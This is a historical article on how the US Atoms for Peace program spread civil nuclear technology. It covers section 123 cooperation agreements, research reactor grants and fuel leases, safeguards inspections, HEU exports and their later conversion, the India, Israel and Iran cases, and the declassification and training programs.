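# How Atoms for Peace Spread Nuclear Technology: Cooperation Agreements, Research Reactors and Training

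## The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the bilateral agreements

Atoms for Peace was a United States program to share civil nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced it in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and from 1955 his administration carried it out mainly through bilateral agreements with partner governments. Partners received research reactors (small reactors that supply neutrons for experiments, isotope production and training rather than generate electricity), enriched uranium to fuel them, declassified technical reports and places on training courses. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran US military and civil nuclear work from 1947 to January 1975, supplied the fuel and much of the training. The Soviet Union began a smaller program in 1955. Scholars still disagree about whether the transfers slowed or accelerated the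 spread of nuclear weapons, and much of the disagreement is about what partners received and on what terms.

### Reactor fuel and weapons material

A reactor runs on a controlled chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 (U-235), the nucleus usually splits, giving off heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split U-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons through collisions. Ordinary water, graphite and heavy water (water containing deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen) can all be used as moderators.

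Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which slow neutrons hardly ever split. A reactor can still run on natural uranium if its moderator absorbs very few neutrons, as graphite and heavy water do. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so a reactor that uses it needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of U-235. Enriched fuel also allows a small, low-power and therefore cheap reactor to produce an intense supply of neutrons, as Atomic Energy Commission staff explained in *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954).

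Uranium can yield weapons material in two ways. A plant that can enrich uranium to 20% U-235 can also enrich it to the roughly 90% that weapons typically use. By convention, uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). In a working reactor, some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in weapons once it is chemically separated from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. A country that exports reactor fuel therefore has to keep track of both the uranium it sends and the plutonium that forms in it.

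### From the 1946 Act to the offer of 1953

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred almost all nuclear exports from the United States. The federal government owned all fissionable material, and the AEC could not send it abroad. Americans also could not exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against weapons use existed, which it never did.

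By 1953 secrecy had become less useful. The Soviet Union had the bomb, and Britain and Canada were developing reactors that they might soon sell. In a history of its foreign assistance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, gives both developments as reasons for Eisenhower's change of policy. In his speech Eisenhower proposed that the United States and other governments hand over part of their uranium stockpiles to a new body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would use the material in agriculture and medicine, and to supply electricity "in the power-starved areas of the world". He also intended the pool to slow the arms race, since uranium given to the agency would be unavailable for weapons. The Soviet government did not accept this second purpose, according to the *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on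 Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957), an internal review for the National Security Council.

Negotiations to create the IAEA took years. Governments agreed on its statute only in October 1956, and the agency opened in 1957. The National Security Council did not want to wait, and in 1954 it recommended immediate help with small reactors under bilateral agreements, which required only the partner's consent. By January 1955 officials were calling these agreements an interim program, to run alongside the talks on the agency. Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge* reported that Morehead Patterson, the US representative in those talks, had told an industry audience about bilateral agreements under way with Britain, Canada, Belgium and Italy.

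The hurry also had a good deal to do with politics. The *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955), a report of the Operations Coordinating Board, the interagency body that coordinated national security policy, contained a calendar for releasing news about peaceful uses of nuclear energy before and after weapons tests, "in order to reduce attention to nuclear weapons news items". Two years later, the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission counted among the program's successes that it had shown non-communist countries that their interests lay in close association with Washington.

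### The section 123 procedure

Congress had removed the legal obstacle with a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Section 123 of the Act lets the United States export reactors or nuclear fuel only to a partner with an Agreement for Cooperation. Its original wording, reprinted in *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation in the Civil Uses* (1957), a paper for the American Society of International Law, sets out three steps for making a civil agreement.

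The AEC began by submitting the proposed agreement to the President with its recommendation. The draft had to state the terms, duration, nature and scope of the cooperation, and it had to contain three guaranties from the partner:

- it would maintain the security safeguards and standards set out in the agreement;
- it would not use transferred material for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose;
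- it would not pass material or secret data to unauthorized persons or out of its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed.

The President then had to approve the draft and determine in writing that it would promote "the common defense and security" and pose no unreasonable risk to it. Finally, the agreement had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session. Unlike a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, an Agreement for Cooperation required no vote under Section 123 and went ahead unless Congress passed a law against it.

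Turkey was the first country to go through the procedure. Eisenhower approved the proposed agreement on the AEC's recommendation on 3 May 1955 and promised to send the text promptly to the Joint Committee (*Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, 1955). Keeley (2024), in *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, dates both signature and entry into force to 10 June. The AEC agreed to lease Turkey up to 6 kg of U-235 from the 100 kg that Eisenhower had set aside for research abroad, which was enough to lease that amount to sixteen countries.

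### The agreement with Israel, clause by clause

Israel's agreement followed on 12 July 1955 and took effect the same day. Ambassador Abba Eban signed for Israel, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss and an assistant secretary of state signed for the United States. The agreement has ten short articles, and its full text is in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955).

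The two governments agreed to exchange information on the design and operation of research reactors, health and safety, and the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry (Article I). Article V prohibited anyone from communicating Restricted Data, the legal category of secret US information on weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for energy. It also barred the United States from supplying any equipment or service that would reveal such data. The governments could share information that AEC officials had declassified, and those officials were declassifying a great deal.

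The central provisions concern fuel. Under Article II, the AEC leased enriched uranium to Israel for research reactors, so the United States kept ownership. Israel could hold no more than 6 kg of U-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to at most 20%, plus whatever extra the AEC thought necessary to keep a reactor running while used fuel was cooling or in transit. Israel had to return fuel elements that needed replacing and could not alter their form or content beforehand without American agreement. These terms ruled out reprocessing and meant that the plutonium in the used fuel went back too.

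Research reactors produced little plutonium. According to AEC staff figures for a 30-megawatt reactor, one of the largest research types, fuel enriched to 20% would yield about 0.6 grams a day, against less than 0.02 grams for fuel enriched to 93%, which contains hardly any U-238. At the same rate per megawatt, a 1-megawatt reactor using 20% fuel would yield roughly 7 grams a year. The IAEA puts the amount of plutonium that matters for one weapon at 8 kg.

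Several provisions gave private business a role. The AEC could sell or lease reactor materials that Israel could not buy commercially, a category broad enough to include heavy water (Article III). Firms and individuals in the two countries could deal directly with each other, subject to licenses and the ban on Restricted Data (Article IV). An American manufacturer could therefore sell a reactor to an Israeli institute while the two governments handled the fuel.

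Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections meant to show that nuclear material has not gone to weapons. Article VI left most of this work to Israel, which undertook to maintain whatever safeguards were necessary, keep records of the reactor's power levels and fuel burn-up, and report on them to the AEC once a year. If the AEC asked, its representatives could observe the leased material and the reactor "from time to time". In Article VII Israel guaranteed, as section 123 required, that there would be no use for weapons, weapons research or other military purposes, and no unauthorized transfer. The agreement ran for five years, after which Article VIII required Israel to deliver all leased fuel to a site in the United States at its own expense, unless the parties renewed the agreement. They renewed it several times.

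### How much was 6 kg?

Six kilograms of U-235 at 20% enrichment means 30 kg of uranium. The AEC's staff had worked out in 1954 why a figure of this size might be tolerable. The National Security Council wanted fuel for export to be of less than "weapons quality", but nobody had ever defined that. The staff judged uranium of up to 10% safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20% they proposed to limit the total held by any one country to

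M = 2 / C^1.7

where M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C the fraction of U-235. For C = 0.2 this gives 31 kg, almost exactly the 30 kg in the Israeli agreement. The formula was an estimate of the uranium needed for a single weapon of one kiloton, so the permitted stock lay just below a theoretical bomb. The staff added that building one from such material "would require the utmost ingenuity".

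Enrichment was limited to 20% rather than 10% because of the amount of U-235 the reactors would need. Going from 93% fuel to 20% raised that amount by only a fifth to a quarter, whereas at 10% a reactor might need two or three times as much. At 20%, a typical pool reactor required 3 kg of U-235 and the large 30-megawatt type required 5.75 kg, so a ceiling of 6 kg was enough for either.

By the standard the IAEA later adopted, the margin was much wider than the staff thought. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude the making of one nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of contained U-235 for HEU and 75 kg for uranium enriched to less than 20%. Fuel at exactly 20% falls on the boundary, so the 6 kg ceiling was about a quarter of a significant quantity if the fuel is counted as HEU and 8% if it is not.

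The stock in the country could, however, exceed 30 kg of uranium, because the allowance for cooling and shipment had no upper limit except the AEC's own judgment. The 20% cap also protected less against a partner with an enrichment plant, which could in principle have turned the 6 kg of U-235 into nearly 7 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. That amount was still far below the IAEA's quantity but above what the AEC's formula allowed at that enrichment. In 1955 none of the research partners had such a plant.

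The larger gap was that Israel's promises about military use covered only material, equipment and devices from the United States. They did not apply to a reactor that Israel might build by itself or with another supplier's help, or to the uranium it used and the plutonium it produced. The agreement therefore did not cover the reactor at Dimona, which Israel built with French help from the late 1950s. The no-weapons guaranty also did not cover information or the skills people gained by working on an American-fueled reactor. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission recognized the general problem in the 1957 review, which noted that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, seemed to be planning for domestic or uncontrolled sources of nuclear material. They also warned that the policy's stated aim was only to prevent diversion of the supplied fuel, although plutonium produced in exported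 reactors might matter as much or more. They had no experience to draw on, because no inspection had yet taken place under any of the agreements.

### Counting the agreements

Keeley lists 21 agreements signed between 10 June and 11 August 1955, thirteen of them in July, and an agreement with Japan brought the year's total to 22. Nineteen of the 22 were research agreements like those with Turkey and Israel. The other three, with Britain, Canada and Belgium, also covered power reactors. All three countries had been partners in the wartime bomb project, Belgium by supplying uranium from the Congo.

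By April 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 agreements. The 1957 paper *United States Bilateral Agreements* lists 35 partners for research agreements and eight for broader agreements covering power reactors. The Netherlands and Switzerland appear in both groups, so the total is 41 countries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a lower figure of 33 signatory nations for that year, probably because some of the negotiated agreements had not yet been signed or taken effect. Ecuador and Nicaragua had not signed by that April, and Costa Rica signed in 1956 but its agreement took effect only in 1961. By Keeley's dates, 33 agreements were in force at the start of April 1957.

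Counted by the same dates, at least 44 agreements were in force at the end of 1959, covering 42 countries, with a separate agreement for a reactor in West Berlin. That was at least eleven more than in April 1957, mainly because agreements already negotiated by then had since taken effect. West Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan had each replaced a research agreement with a broader one that covered power reactors. About a dozen of the 44 were now of that type, and some thirty were still for research alone. The United States had also concluded agreements with Euratom, the nuclear community of six West European states, and with the IAEA. The small research agreements with Chile, Lebanon and Pakistan lapsed in the summer of 1960, when their first five years were up.

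### The 1978 Act and the agreements in force today

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress amended section 123 through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The section now contains nine criteria instead of the three guaranties of 1954. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), describes them. Safeguards on what the United States supplies must continue in perpetuity, whereas the Israeli agreement of 1955 had a first term of five years, renewable by mutual agreement. The partner needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material, or any material produced with supplied equipment, and before it stores plutonium or HEU from the same sources. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its IAEA safeguards, the United States may demand everything back.

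The most important change addresses the gap in the 1955 text. A partner without nuclear weapons must now accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that involve no American supplies. But a standard agreement does not stop a country from buying enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere and using it on other suppliers' uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. The United Arab Emirates gave up both activities in its 2009 agreement. Some experts want all partners to have to do the same, but the law does not require it.

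Congress also has 90 days of continuous session to consider an agreement, instead of the 30 days it had in Turkey's case. To stop an ordinary agreement, it must still enact a joint resolution of disapproval.

In 2026 there are 26 agreements in force. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan as partners; a single agreement with Euratom covers 27 of the countries. Turkey is listed under a newer agreement, but Israel is not on the list. Israel's 1955 agreement ended in April 1977, though an exchange of notes that month kept the safeguards and guaranties in force.

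A twenty-seventh may follow soon. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026, and it is expected to enter into force in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states. At the start of the month, two Democratic senators were seeking a vote to block it, according to Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The agreement could allow uranium enrichment in the kingdom, depending on a two-year joint study of whether it would pay. It also provides for bilateral safeguards at the installations it covers, instead of the IAEA's wider inspection rights under its Additional Protocol. Those safeguards would not apply to other future Saudi facilities.

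## Exporting research reactors and enriched fuel

An Agreement for Cooperation allowed a country to import a reactor, but the country still had to pay for it and find fuel. On 11 June 1955, the day after Turkey signed the first agreement, Eisenhower proposed that the United States pay half the cost of research reactors in "free nations" and supply their fuel. He was speaking at Pennsylvania State University, where he had just inspected a new campus reactor. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Plan of Eisenhower*, he also suggested that countries without the means to use a reactor alone could share one with their neighbors. He offered only technical knowledge for power reactors, to countries prepared to invest their own money.

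### Grants and sales

Each grant was $350,000, whatever the reactor cost, and for most buyers this was far less than half the cost of the project. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, circulated by the National Security Council's executive secretary, James Lay, lists nineteen grants made by June 1959. They totaled $6.65 million, about 14% of the projects' estimated cost of $47.27 million. The grant covered 43% of the $820,000 cost of Thailand's 1-megawatt reactor project, but only 3.5% of the $10 million cost of Belgium's 25-megawatt reactor. The project costs probably included buildings and laboratories, so the grants would have covered a larger share of the cost of the reactors themselves.

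The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts 26 reactor grants by 1962, when the most generous period of funding ended. At the full amount of $350,000 each, these come to $9.1 million, close to the roughly $9 million usually cited as the program's total. Nineteen other nations received smaller grants for laboratory equipment, which suited countries that could not yet run a reactor.

American manufacturers competed hard for the orders. In their 1957 review, the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission counted about a dozen firms offering reactors for export and eight more selling design, engineering or construction services. By February 1957, six firms had contracts for sixteen reactors. The review reports twelve buyer countries, but its sales list names only ten, counting West Berlin with West Germany: Brazil, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Venezuela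 and West Germany.

Half of the sixteen were pool reactors, in which the fuel hangs in an open pool of ordinary water that acts as moderator, coolant and radiation shield. Babcock & Wilcox sold one to São Paulo, International General Electric one to Madrid, and AMF Atomics one each to Greece, Amsterdam and Munich. Four were tank reactors, which enclose the core in a vessel and can run at higher power. Two of these, for Italy and Japan, used heavy water. The other four were "water boilers", very small reactors fueled by a uranium salt dissolved in water. Atomics International sold them to Denmark, Tokyo, Frankfurt and West Berlin. By June 1959, seventeen American-made research reactors were operating abroad and sixteen more were under construction.

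### The terms for fuel

On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kg of U-235 for use abroad, two hundred times the 100 kg he had first reserved for research. A year later the United States had committed about 11,200 kg of it, including 5,000 kg promised to the IAEA. The commitments were much larger than the quantities in the agreements, because planners tripled each one to allow for fuel in the supply "pipe-line". An agreement for 6 kg therefore required a reserve of 18 kg, though not all of it would be in the partner's country at once. American plants would hold another 4,000 kg while they turned it into fuel elements.

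In November 1956 Eisenhower approved new financial terms. The price of U-235 in 20% enriched uranium fell from $25 a gram to about $16. Users paid for turning the uranium into fuel, and the United States credited them for any U-235 it later recovered. It also offered to buy the plutonium formed in the fuel for $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. At that price, 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's later measure for one weapon, was worth $96,000.

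These terms mattered most for power reactors, since partners generally leased fuel for research reactors and had to return it. The buy-back made the cost of nuclear electricity easier to predict and gave partners a financial reason to sell their plutonium. But the buy-back was only an offer, and a government that wanted plutonium for weapons was unlikely to sell it for $12 a gram.

Cheap enriched fuel also gave American designs an advantage. The United States had large enrichment plants, built for its weapons program, and few other countries could supply such fuel. A buyer of an American light-water reactor, which is moderated and cooled by ordinary water, therefore depended on the United States for fuel as long as the reactor ran. According to the NRC, officials believed this dependence also served non-proliferation, because it tied buyers to American and IAEA safeguards.

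Dependence on American fuel also gave countries a reason to choose other reactors. An earlier *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, covering the first half of 1958, acknowledged that countries might hesitate to commit to reactors that only the United States could fuel. They could build natural-uranium reactors instead. By 1959 natural uranium was in surplus worldwide, and the United States was struggling to persuade other sellers to insist on safeguards. Natural-uranium reactors also produce far more plutonium than research reactors that use enriched fuel. The fuel policy therefore had the least influence over the governments that most wanted independence, and it gave them a reason to choose the reactors best suited to making weapons material.

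### Inspections in practice

As of early 1957, no American inspector had visited a reactor abroad. By June 1958, AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors in other countries without difficulty. Lay's 1958 memorandum warned, however, that finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system would be a formidable problem.

The AEC described a typical inspection in material for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). It planned visits every six months, and about three weeks before each one it usually asked the American embassy to notify the host government. The inspectors compared the country's records with the AEC's own and then checked the fuel:

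- They counted unused fuel elements, compared serial numbers where these were available, and scanned some of the elements with a gamma-ray spectrometer to confirm that they contained enriched uranium.
- They counted used elements in storage and looked for the blue glow, called Cerenkov radiation, that highly radioactive fuel gives off under water.
- They checked the reactor's power records against the temperature and flow of its cooling water. In a pool reactor they could also count the elements in the core from above.

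Inspectors usually could not measure the uranium in a working core directly. A full analysis came only when the used fuel reached a reprocessing plant in the United States or another plant under safeguards, perhaps years later. The operator controlled the power instruments and could falsify their readings, and advance notice of inspections gave a dishonest operator time to prepare. These weaknesses were tolerable for a small reactor whose operator had to return the fuel.

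The United States wanted the IAEA to take over this work, since governments would find an international inspector easier to accept and the same rules could cover other suppliers' exports. The agency adopted a safeguards system for reactors of under 100 megawatts in 1961 and extended it to larger ones in 1964. It scheduled visits often enough for inspectors to detect a diversion of 200 grams of fissionable material between visits, which meant up to six visits a year for a 100-megawatt reactor.

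Japan was the first partner to transfer safeguards to the IAEA, under an agreement signed with the United States and the agency on 23 September 1963. By April 1965 eleven more countries had signed such agreements, among them Argentina, Iran, South Africa and Taiwan. American negotiators had used the renewal of cooperation agreements as leverage. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that they had granted Israel only short extensions while trying to persuade it to accept IAEA inspectors, and had agreed to a ten-year extension once it did.

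Bilateral inspections continued elsewhere, even where relations were poor. Indonesia had a 250-kilowatt American reactor and about 3 kg of enriched uranium. An American inspector accounted for all the material there in January 1965. A few months later, senators were discussing a possible break in diplomatic relations.

The IAEA then had eleven inspectors, each from a different country, and they had visited about twenty facilities. One of them, an Argentinian, arrived unannounced at the Yankee power plant in Massachusetts, which the United States had voluntarily opened to inspection. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the agency, told the committee that nearly all the reactors under the bilateral agreements were small. He said the real test would come over the next four or five years, with power plants that produced significant amounts of plutonium.

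### From 20% fuel to HEU, and back

In March 1958, while the inspection system was taking shape, the AEC relaxed its limit on enrichment and allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 90% for research and materials-testing reactors. A single core could contain no more than 8 kg of U-235, and the partner had to accept the fuller safeguards of the power-reactor agreements. Lay's 1958 memorandum gives two reasons for the change: more highly enriched fuel made reactors more efficient and economical, and American manufacturers were having considerable trouble making sound fuel elements from 20% uranium. For the same amount of U-235, an element made with 20% uranium must hold four and a half times as much uranium as one made with 90%.

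The new limit abandoned the caution of 1954. At 90% enrichment, 8.9 kg of uranium contains 8 kg of U-235. The formula AEC staff had used to estimate the material needed for a small weapon gives 2.4 kg at that enrichment, so one core could now contain nearly four times that amount. The 8 kg limit was also about a third of the IAEA's later "significant quantity" for HEU.

Exports at the higher enrichment began quickly. Lay's 1959 memorandum lists shipments for roughly the nine months to June 1959, including about 25 kg of U-235 at 90% enrichment, for Australia, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, and about 40 kg at around 20%. By then, total exports of U-235 at all enrichments had reached 286 kg. By the early 1990s the United States had exported more than 17 tonnes of HEU, much of it to western Europe and some of it for experimental power reactors.

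India's nuclear explosion in 1974 changed American views of this trade. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), written by Congress's auditors, cites an official estimate that about forty countries would have enough material for at least a few bombs by 1985. In 1978 the Department of Energy began a program to convert research reactors to fuel enriched to less than 20%. Its engineers developed denser fuels, above all a compound of uranium and silicon dispersed in aluminum. These packed more uranium into each fuel plate, so most reactors could keep enough U-235 in their cores at the lower enrichment. The difficulty of doing this had helped push the AEC towards 90% fuel.

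A related effort brought HEU back to the United States. The government stopped accepting used HEU fuel from abroad in 1988 but resumed in 1996, partly because operators had little reason to convert their reactors if they could not dispose of the old fuel. Later programs helped return Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia.

By 2025 more than a hundred research reactors and isotope-production facilities worldwide had converted or shut down. American-led programs had removed or disposed of more than 7 tonnes of HEU and plutonium, and over thirty countries had given up all their HEU. These totals include material from other suppliers, so they do not show what share of the American exports came back. Some high-performance reactors, including several in the United States, still used HEU because their compact cores need even denser fuel to convert.

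Iraq had shown why the effort was worthwhile. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash project to extract HEU for a bomb from French- and Soviet-supplied reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The 1991 Gulf War ended the project before Iraq could produce a weapon.

### How much plutonium could the reactors make?

One can roughly estimate a reactor's plutonium output from its power and fuel. The AEC staff's 1954 figures work out to about 0.02 grams per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat for one day) with fuel enriched to 20%, and less than 0.0007 grams with fuel enriched to 93%. For natural uranium, Lay's 1959 memorandum reports that France's G-1 reactor produced 12 kg a year at 40 megawatts, which works out to 0.82 grams per megawatt-day. The figure for the larger French G-2 is about a tenth lower.

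The table applies these rates to a 5-megawatt pool reactor, the size of those in Israel and Iran, and to two natural-uranium reactors, CIRUS in India and Dimona in Israel. It assumes full power all year, which no reactor achieves, so actual output would be lower. The French reactors used graphite instead of heavy water, so the last two rows are approximate.

| Reactor | Fuel | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
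|---|---|---|---|
| Pool reactor, 5 MW | 93% enriched | about 1 g | over 6,000 years |
| Pool reactor, 5 MW | 20% enriched | about 36 g | about 220 years |
| CIRUS, 40 MW | natural uranium | about 12 kg | 8 months |
| Dimona, 26 MW (official rating) | natural uranium | about 8 kg | 1 year |

CIRUS could make over three hundred times as much plutonium as a pool reactor using fuel enriched to 20%. Its power was only eight times greater, and the rest of the difference came from the fuel.

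### India, Israel and Iran

India received less American nuclear equipment than many smaller countries, yet it is the clearest case of supplies for peaceful use contributing to a nuclear explosion. India built its first reactor, a pool type, and ran it on British fuel. Canada helped build the second, CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India had no Agreement for Cooperation with Washington at the time, and the sale did not require one. India promised Canada and the United States that it would use their contributions for peaceful purposes, but it accepted no inspections. It also made some of the reactor's fuel itself and did not have to return any of the fuel.

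India separated plutonium from CIRUS fuel in its own reprocessing plant and used it in the device it exploded on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promises. Canada rejected that argument and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

It is harder to judge how much the American heavy water mattered. India opened its own heavy-water plant in 1962 and could probably have started CIRUS a few years later without foreign supplies. The test came fourteen years after the reactor started, so the sale may have saved time without deciding the outcome. But it left the United States with no right to inspect a reactor it had helped start.

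Israel had one reactor supplied by the United States under their cooperation agreement and another supplied by France outside it. By 1965 the American-supplied pool reactor at Nahal Soreq ran at 5 megawatts, and its fuel limit had risen from 6 to 10 kg of U-235. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it was used for isotope production and nuclear physics. Asked whether Israel planned to build other reactors under the agreement, he said it did not. The French-supplied reactor at Dimona had by then been running for more than a year.

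Dimona used natural uranium and heavy water, had an underground reprocessing plant, and was never under IAEA safeguards. Most outside experts believe it produced the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons, which Israel has neither confirmed nor denied possessing. The controls at Soreq appear to have kept the American fuel in civil use. The Soreq reactor may still have contributed to the weapons by giving Israeli scientists experience, which is much harder to trace than fuel.

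Iran's agreement took effect in April 1959, and its American-built 5-megawatt pool reactor in Tehran started up in 1967 with 93% enriched fuel. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. Argentina redesigned the core to use fuel enriched to just under 20%, which it delivered in 1993. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards throughout, but Iran used it for undeclared experiments. Iran admitted in 2003 that its scientists had irradiated uranium there in the late 1980s and early 1990s and separated plutonium from it in a nearby laboratory. They obtained only milligrams of plutonium, too little to be useful, but learned about the process.

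The reactor's need for fuel later had a larger effect. By 2009 the fuel supplied by Argentina was running low, and talks on exchanging Iranian low-enriched uranium for finished fuel failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed fuel for the reactor. Its centrifuge designs came from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, not from Atoms for Peace. But enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, so meeting a real civil need brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade material.

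Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67%, and the other parties agreed to make fuel for the Tehran reactor available from abroad. In January 2021, after the United States had left the agreement, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20%. That April it began enriching to 60%, three times the level the reactor's fuel required.

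## Declassified information, the Geneva conference and training

From 1955 the AEC opened much of its technical literature to other countries and admitted thousands of foreigners to its courses and laboratories. It had less control over this knowledge than over the fuel it leased, which it could count and eventually take back.

### What the classification guide released

The AEC sorted its information with a classification guide, a list of topics marked public or secret. Reviewers checked each report against the list, so changing one entry could declassify many documents. Britain and Canada knew many of the same secrets from the wartime bomb project, so the three governments coordinated their revisions.

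They revised the guide in 1955 and again in December 1956. According to the historian John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, the AEC had reviewed 25,000 technical reports by February 1956. It declassified about a third of them completely and opened about a quarter to industrial engineers with a limited security clearance.

The second revision released all the information essential to designing, building and operating civilian power reactors. Until then, agreements on power reactors had required special security arrangements because the partner would receive secret data. In early 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission were negotiating power agreements with fifteen more countries, and they expected the change to speed up the talks.

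The releases also covered much of what a country needs to obtain plutonium. GAO found that by 1979 nearly all the basic chemistry and practical technology of reprocessing was public, as were methods for making heavy water and for isolating and handling plutonium metal. The AEC had released the plutonium work to encourage the use of plutonium as reactor fuel, but a weapons program needs the same skills. Weapon designs stayed secret, as did some details of how the United States processed fuel from its military reactors.

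Between 1954 and 1968 the AEC also gave 87 depository libraries of this literature to 62 nations and five international organizations. Each library held about 60,000 documents, for a total of more than five million copies. In the early 1960s the AEC lent a full-time technical consultant to Eurochemic, a company that twelve West European countries had set up to build a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium.

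### The Geneva conference of August 1955

The largest release came at the first International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which the United Nations held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had suggested a conference in December 1953, hoping it would win scientists over to Eisenhower's plan. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, helped make it a technical meeting without overt politics.

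GAO counts 1,428 delegates from 73 nations at the Geneva conference, who exchanged more than 1,000 papers. Much of the information in the papers had been secret until shortly before the conference. The Americans contributed over 550 papers and gave engineering details of nuclear plants they were running or building.

The delegation also brought a working reactor, a pool type designed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and had it flown to Geneva and installed in a wooden chalet in the grounds of the Palais des Nations. It ran at 10 kilowatts on 18 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. This fuel contained 3.6 kg of U-235, which was within the 6 kg limit of the research agreements. The designers kept the controls simple, with only three control rods, so that technically qualified visitors could operate it. About 50,000 people came to see the reactor, and Switzerland bought it afterwards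 for $180,000.

In 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission called the conference the program's "greatest concrete accomplishment" so far. One Swiss physicist, however, wrote to a colleague that there was "nothing very interesting" in the conference program, though he enjoyed talking to the Russians, whom Western researchers had hardly met since the war.

Krige argues that these conversations also served as scientific intelligence. In 1950 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had advised the State Department on science and foreign relations. A classified appendix to its report recommended that American scientists gather information through ordinary professional contacts, including international congresses, without raising suspicion. Rabi had served on the panel.

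The competence of the Soviet scientists at Geneva surprised the Americans, as did the number of students in training. When the Soviet physicist Vladimir Veksler described a large particle accelerator nearing completion, the American physicist Frederick Seitz took it as a reason for the Defense Department to fund high-energy physics. Krige has stronger evidence for what the delegates learned than for what anyone had sent them to find out. He cites no instructions to them, and he infers from Rabi's place on the panel that Rabi knew of the possibility.

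His documents on an earlier program are more direct. From 1947 the AEC shipped radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements, used as tracers and in medicine) to foreign researchers. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit their laboratories. These customs of open science gave the AEC a simple form of inspection. Officials later defended training on similar grounds, telling GAO that the United States was more likely to deter proliferation by associating itself with foreign programs than by keeping its distance.

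### Courses at Argonne and Oak Ridge

The main school for foreigners, the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering, opened in March 1955 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, before any country had signed an Agreement for Cooperation. Its first class had 40 students from 20 countries, all from industry, according to Argonne's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). North Carolina State College and Pennsylvania State University taught the parts of the course that did not need a national laboratory.

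Students learned to purify uranium from ore, make it into reactor components, design and run research and power reactors, and design and operate plants for processing radioactive materials, including reprocessing plants. The school encouraged governments to send small groups whose members would specialize in different subjects, so that together they could take home knowledge of the entire field.

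The school closed in 1960 and was replaced by a more advanced International Institute, which ran until June 1965. The institute gave more time to individual research, and its subjects included two methods of separating materials from used fuel, one using molten metals and the other volatile compounds.

GAO counts 413 foreigners from 44 countries at the school and 256 from 29 countries at the institute, 669 in all. Argonne National Laboratory gives higher totals, 420 students by 1959 and 800 by 1965. GAO's figures are better here because they cover only foreigners, while Argonne's 1959 total includes Americans. *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*, an AEC paper for the second Geneva conference in 1958, reports about 85 American participants by the end of 1957, so Americans probably account for much of the difference.

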